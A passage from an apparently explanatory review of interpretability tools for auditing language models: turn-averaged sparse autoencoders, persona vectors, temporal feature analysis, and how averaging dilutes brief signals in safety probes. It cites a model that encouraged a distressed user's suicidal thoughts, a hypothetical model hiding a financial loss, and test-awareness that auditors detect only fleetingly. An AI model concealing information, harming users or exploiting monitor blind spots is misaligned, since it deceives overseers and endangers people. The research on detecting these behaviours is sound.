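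Both tests also compare the features with the text. Claude could write its summaries without access to activations, so an auditor may learn nothing more from a list that matches them well than from reading the reply. Turn-level features would be more valuable if they revealed traits that the text doesn't show, but these tests don't measure whether they do.

Turn-level features may also help explain how earlier turns influence a later one. In a 14-turn conversation, the assistant first refused a user's requests, then complied, and finally repeated itself meaninglessly. Der and colleagues traced the repetition back to a turn-level feature for attempts to override safety rules, and then to features for AI safety disclaimers and nuclear weapons in earlier turns. The same search with per-token features led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". But they built this explanation by hand for one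 conversation. In a more systematic test, they asked eight questions that each depended on a different paragraph of a system prompt, and both kinds of feature identified the right paragraph about equally well.

Anthropic calls the work preliminary, and it covers only one fairly small model, but a later study with another model supports the central idea. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. Of 1,000 randomly chosen features in their SAE, 34.8% represented a stable concept that no simple rule about wording could explain, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary SAE. After they removed giveaway words such as "wait", their SAE still recognised 66% of passages in which a writer abandons one line of reasoning for another, while the ordinary SAE recognised under 5%.

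Surface details that recur throughout a passage, such as formatting or wording, survive averaging, so Wang and colleagues also trained an SAE to predict the average of the neighbouring passage. Neighbouring passages usually share a subject but not their exact words, so this training favours features that represent the subject. Predicting the neighbour's average worked best for finding passages from the same document, while reconstructing a passage's own average worked best for detecting changes in reasoning.

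### Persona vectors

The turn-averaged SAE grew out of work on persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in activation space for a character trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in words, and that researchers can use the vector to monitor, strengthen or suppress the trait.

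*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes in detail how to calculate a persona vector for altruism. The model answers each question twice, once with instructions that encourage the trait and once with instructions that discourage it. Another model scores both answers, and the researchers keep only the pairs in which the instructions worked. The persona vector is the average activation for the answers that show the trait minus the average for the others. Arditi's team found the refusal direction by the same subtraction, but took each activation at one token instead of averaging over a whole reply.

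A persona vector measures one trait that the researcher names in advance, whereas a turn-averaged SAE learns thousands of features without anyone specifying the traits. Der and colleagues checked whether their features would pick up the same traits. When they told the model to be evil, the features whose activity rose most included "Roleplaying as evil personas promising to fulfill harmful requests". But the per-token SAE also had clearly relevant features, including one for "jailbroken" personas giving dangerous instructions, so finding this trait didn't require averaging before the SAE. The rankings were also noisy. When they told the model to invent facts, the top turn-level feature was for declining to make predictions, which is closer to the opposite.

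### What ordinary SAEs assume about time

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that ordinary SAEs miss lasting traits because of an assumption in their training. The reconstruction error and the penalty for using many features both simply add up over tokens. Statisticians can read such a penalty as a prior, a statement of which patterns are likely before one sees the data. A penalty that adds up over tokens corresponds to probabilities that multiply:

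P(f₁, f₂, …, f_T) = P(f₁) × P(f₂) × … × P(f_T),

where f₁ to f_T are the feature strengths at tokens 1 to T. According to this prior, the features at one token are independent of those at every other token. If 2% of tokens come from recipes, for example, a recipe feature should be active on two adjacent tokens only 0.04% of the time. In real text the figure is close to 2%, because recipes go on for many tokens. The prior also implies that the typical number of active features is the same at the start of a text as at the end.

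Lubana and colleagues tested both implications on the activations of two language models. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew steadily with position in the text, so later tokens seem to require more features. Activations also depended strongly on earlier ones. Combinations of the vectors at the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance at the current token. Chance would explain only about 22%, which is the share of variance in random data that 500 random directions would account for in a space of 2,304 dimensions (the size of Gemma 2 2B's vectors).

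Despite the prior, an SAE can learn a feature that stays active for a whole passage, and some per-token features do describe topics. But such a feature takes up some of the SAE's limited capacity for active features at every token, and training doesn't reward keeping it active.

The team's alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

x_t = (predictable part) + (new part).

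An attention step computes the predictable part as a weighted average of the features at earlier tokens, with more weight on tokens that resemble the current one. An ordinary SAE then encodes the remainder, which is the only part that has to be sparse and independent over time.

To see what each part captured, Lubana and colleagues separated the model's activations into slow and fast fluctuations of equal energy and compared both with the features. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow fluctuations and 0.18 with the fast ones, while the new part scored 0.19 with the slow and 0.75 with the fast. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.36 and 0.54, so they match the fast fluctuations more closely.

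The predictable part also recovered structure that ordinary SAEs missed. In 50 short stories with clear events, its values were much more alike for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. When the team grouped tokens by their ordinary SAE features, the groups mostly reflected which words the tokens were. In chats, the predictable part separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. It also matched the correct structure of sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, while the ordinary SAE's features matched the misleading reading.

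This success is partly built in, because a weighted average of earlier tokens must change slowly. The smoothness is therefore weak evidence, though averaging doesn't explain why the changes coincide with events in a story. The causal evidence is also weak. In a task where the model had to learn from the prompt which of nine words could follow one another, the team replaced the predictable part for the current word with that for another. The model's predictions changed as expected for four of the nine words. The method worked less well in a late layer of a Llama model, where the new part accounted for most of the reconstruction.

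*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary design but trains a fifth of the features to have similar values on adjacent tokens. Like Temporal Feature Analysis, it gives a value at every token, so both methods can find lasting traits without discarding brief events.

### What an average leaves out

When features are averaged over a whole reply, whether an auditor sees a brief event depends on how much else the model wrote. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token report on a company's finances and, at two tokens, decides to leave out a loss. A feature for concealment has a strength of 40 at those two tokens and zero elsewhere, so its average is 80/1,000, or 0.08. A "financial report" feature with a strength of 2 on every token has an average of 2. If the weakest of the 128 features the SAE keeps has a strength of 0.3, the SAE drops concealment from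 the list. In a 100-token report, the same two tokens would give an average of 0.8, and the feature would stay on the list.

Averaging over a turn can remove a feature entirely, not just dilute it. An ordinary SAE sets negative values to zero at each token, but turn averaging happens before that step, so negative values lower the average. If the encoder's value for concealment is 40 at two tokens in a 1,000-token turn and −0.1 at the other 998, the average is (80 − 99.8)/1,000, or about −0.02. The SAE then sets the feature to zero, even if it has no limit on how many features it can keep.

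Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this kind of dilution in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), using probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.69% of short harmful requests, but 99.13% of those surrounded by very long harmless text. A probe based on the highest scores missed only 0.4% of the requests in long text. It also raised false alarms on 7.76% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the averaging probe, as expected when a single misleading token can trigger it.

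An intermediate unit gave a better balance. A probe that averaged over windows of ten tokens and then took the highest average missed 3.03% of the long harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1.23% of the harmless ones. The probes also differed in other ways, so the window may not account for all of the improvement. The best choice also depends on the task. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the final token alone worked best for environmental content, while the highest value worked best for social and governance content.

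A researcher who averages a turn can still return to the separate tokens, as a neuroscientist can return to single trials after averaging them. Der and colleagues also built a nested SAE that covers both levels. All of its features reconstruct each token, and half of them must also reconstruct the turn average. It reconstructed tokens almost as well as an ordinary SAE and found the wrong answer in the number puzzle. But its feature lists were much less complete descriptions and won only 31.5% of comparisons.

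### Which safety-relevant properties last

Persona is the best candidate for a lasting property. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) averaged the activations of models playing hundreds of roles and found a direction that separates the usual helpful assistant from other characters. In one conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the assistant end of this direction over successive turns and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within a normal range along the direction reduced such behaviour. This is good evidence that persona changes over turns and affects what the model does. But each measurement was an average over a whole turn, so it can't show how steady the persona was within a turn.

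The evidence is less favourable to the idea that distress also lasts through a whole reply, though human moods make it seem likely. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by averaging over the tokens of short stories. Read token by token, the activations followed whichever emotion was relevant to the current phrase, not a constant mood of the speaker. A probe they then trained to find a constant mood did well on dialogues like its training data, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content. Instead of keeping a constant record of a character's emotion, the model may look it up through attention when needed. A turn average could still detect distress that comes up in many phrases, but it would miss a short outburst in a long, calm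 reply.

These emotion directions also show that researchers can find a clean direction by averaging over many stories and then read it on single tokens, without averaging again.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is probably often brief. In the audits of Claude Opus 4.6, the natural language autoencoders flagged it at very few token positions. Refusal is harder to classify because in Sarvam-30B it developed over the course of the reply, and an average over the whole reply would mix its early and late stages.

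A single decision, such as whether to leave the loss out of the financial report, is the most likely to be brief. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested turn-averaged features on a decision whose position was known. A decision could also have lasting effects, because later tokens can attend to the place where the model made it. A feature for concealment might therefore stay active through the rest of the report. Turn-level features could then reveal that the model was concealing something, but researchers would need the separate tokens to find where the concealment began. They could test this by training a model to make a choice at a known token and measuring how long the signal lasts in replies of different lengths.
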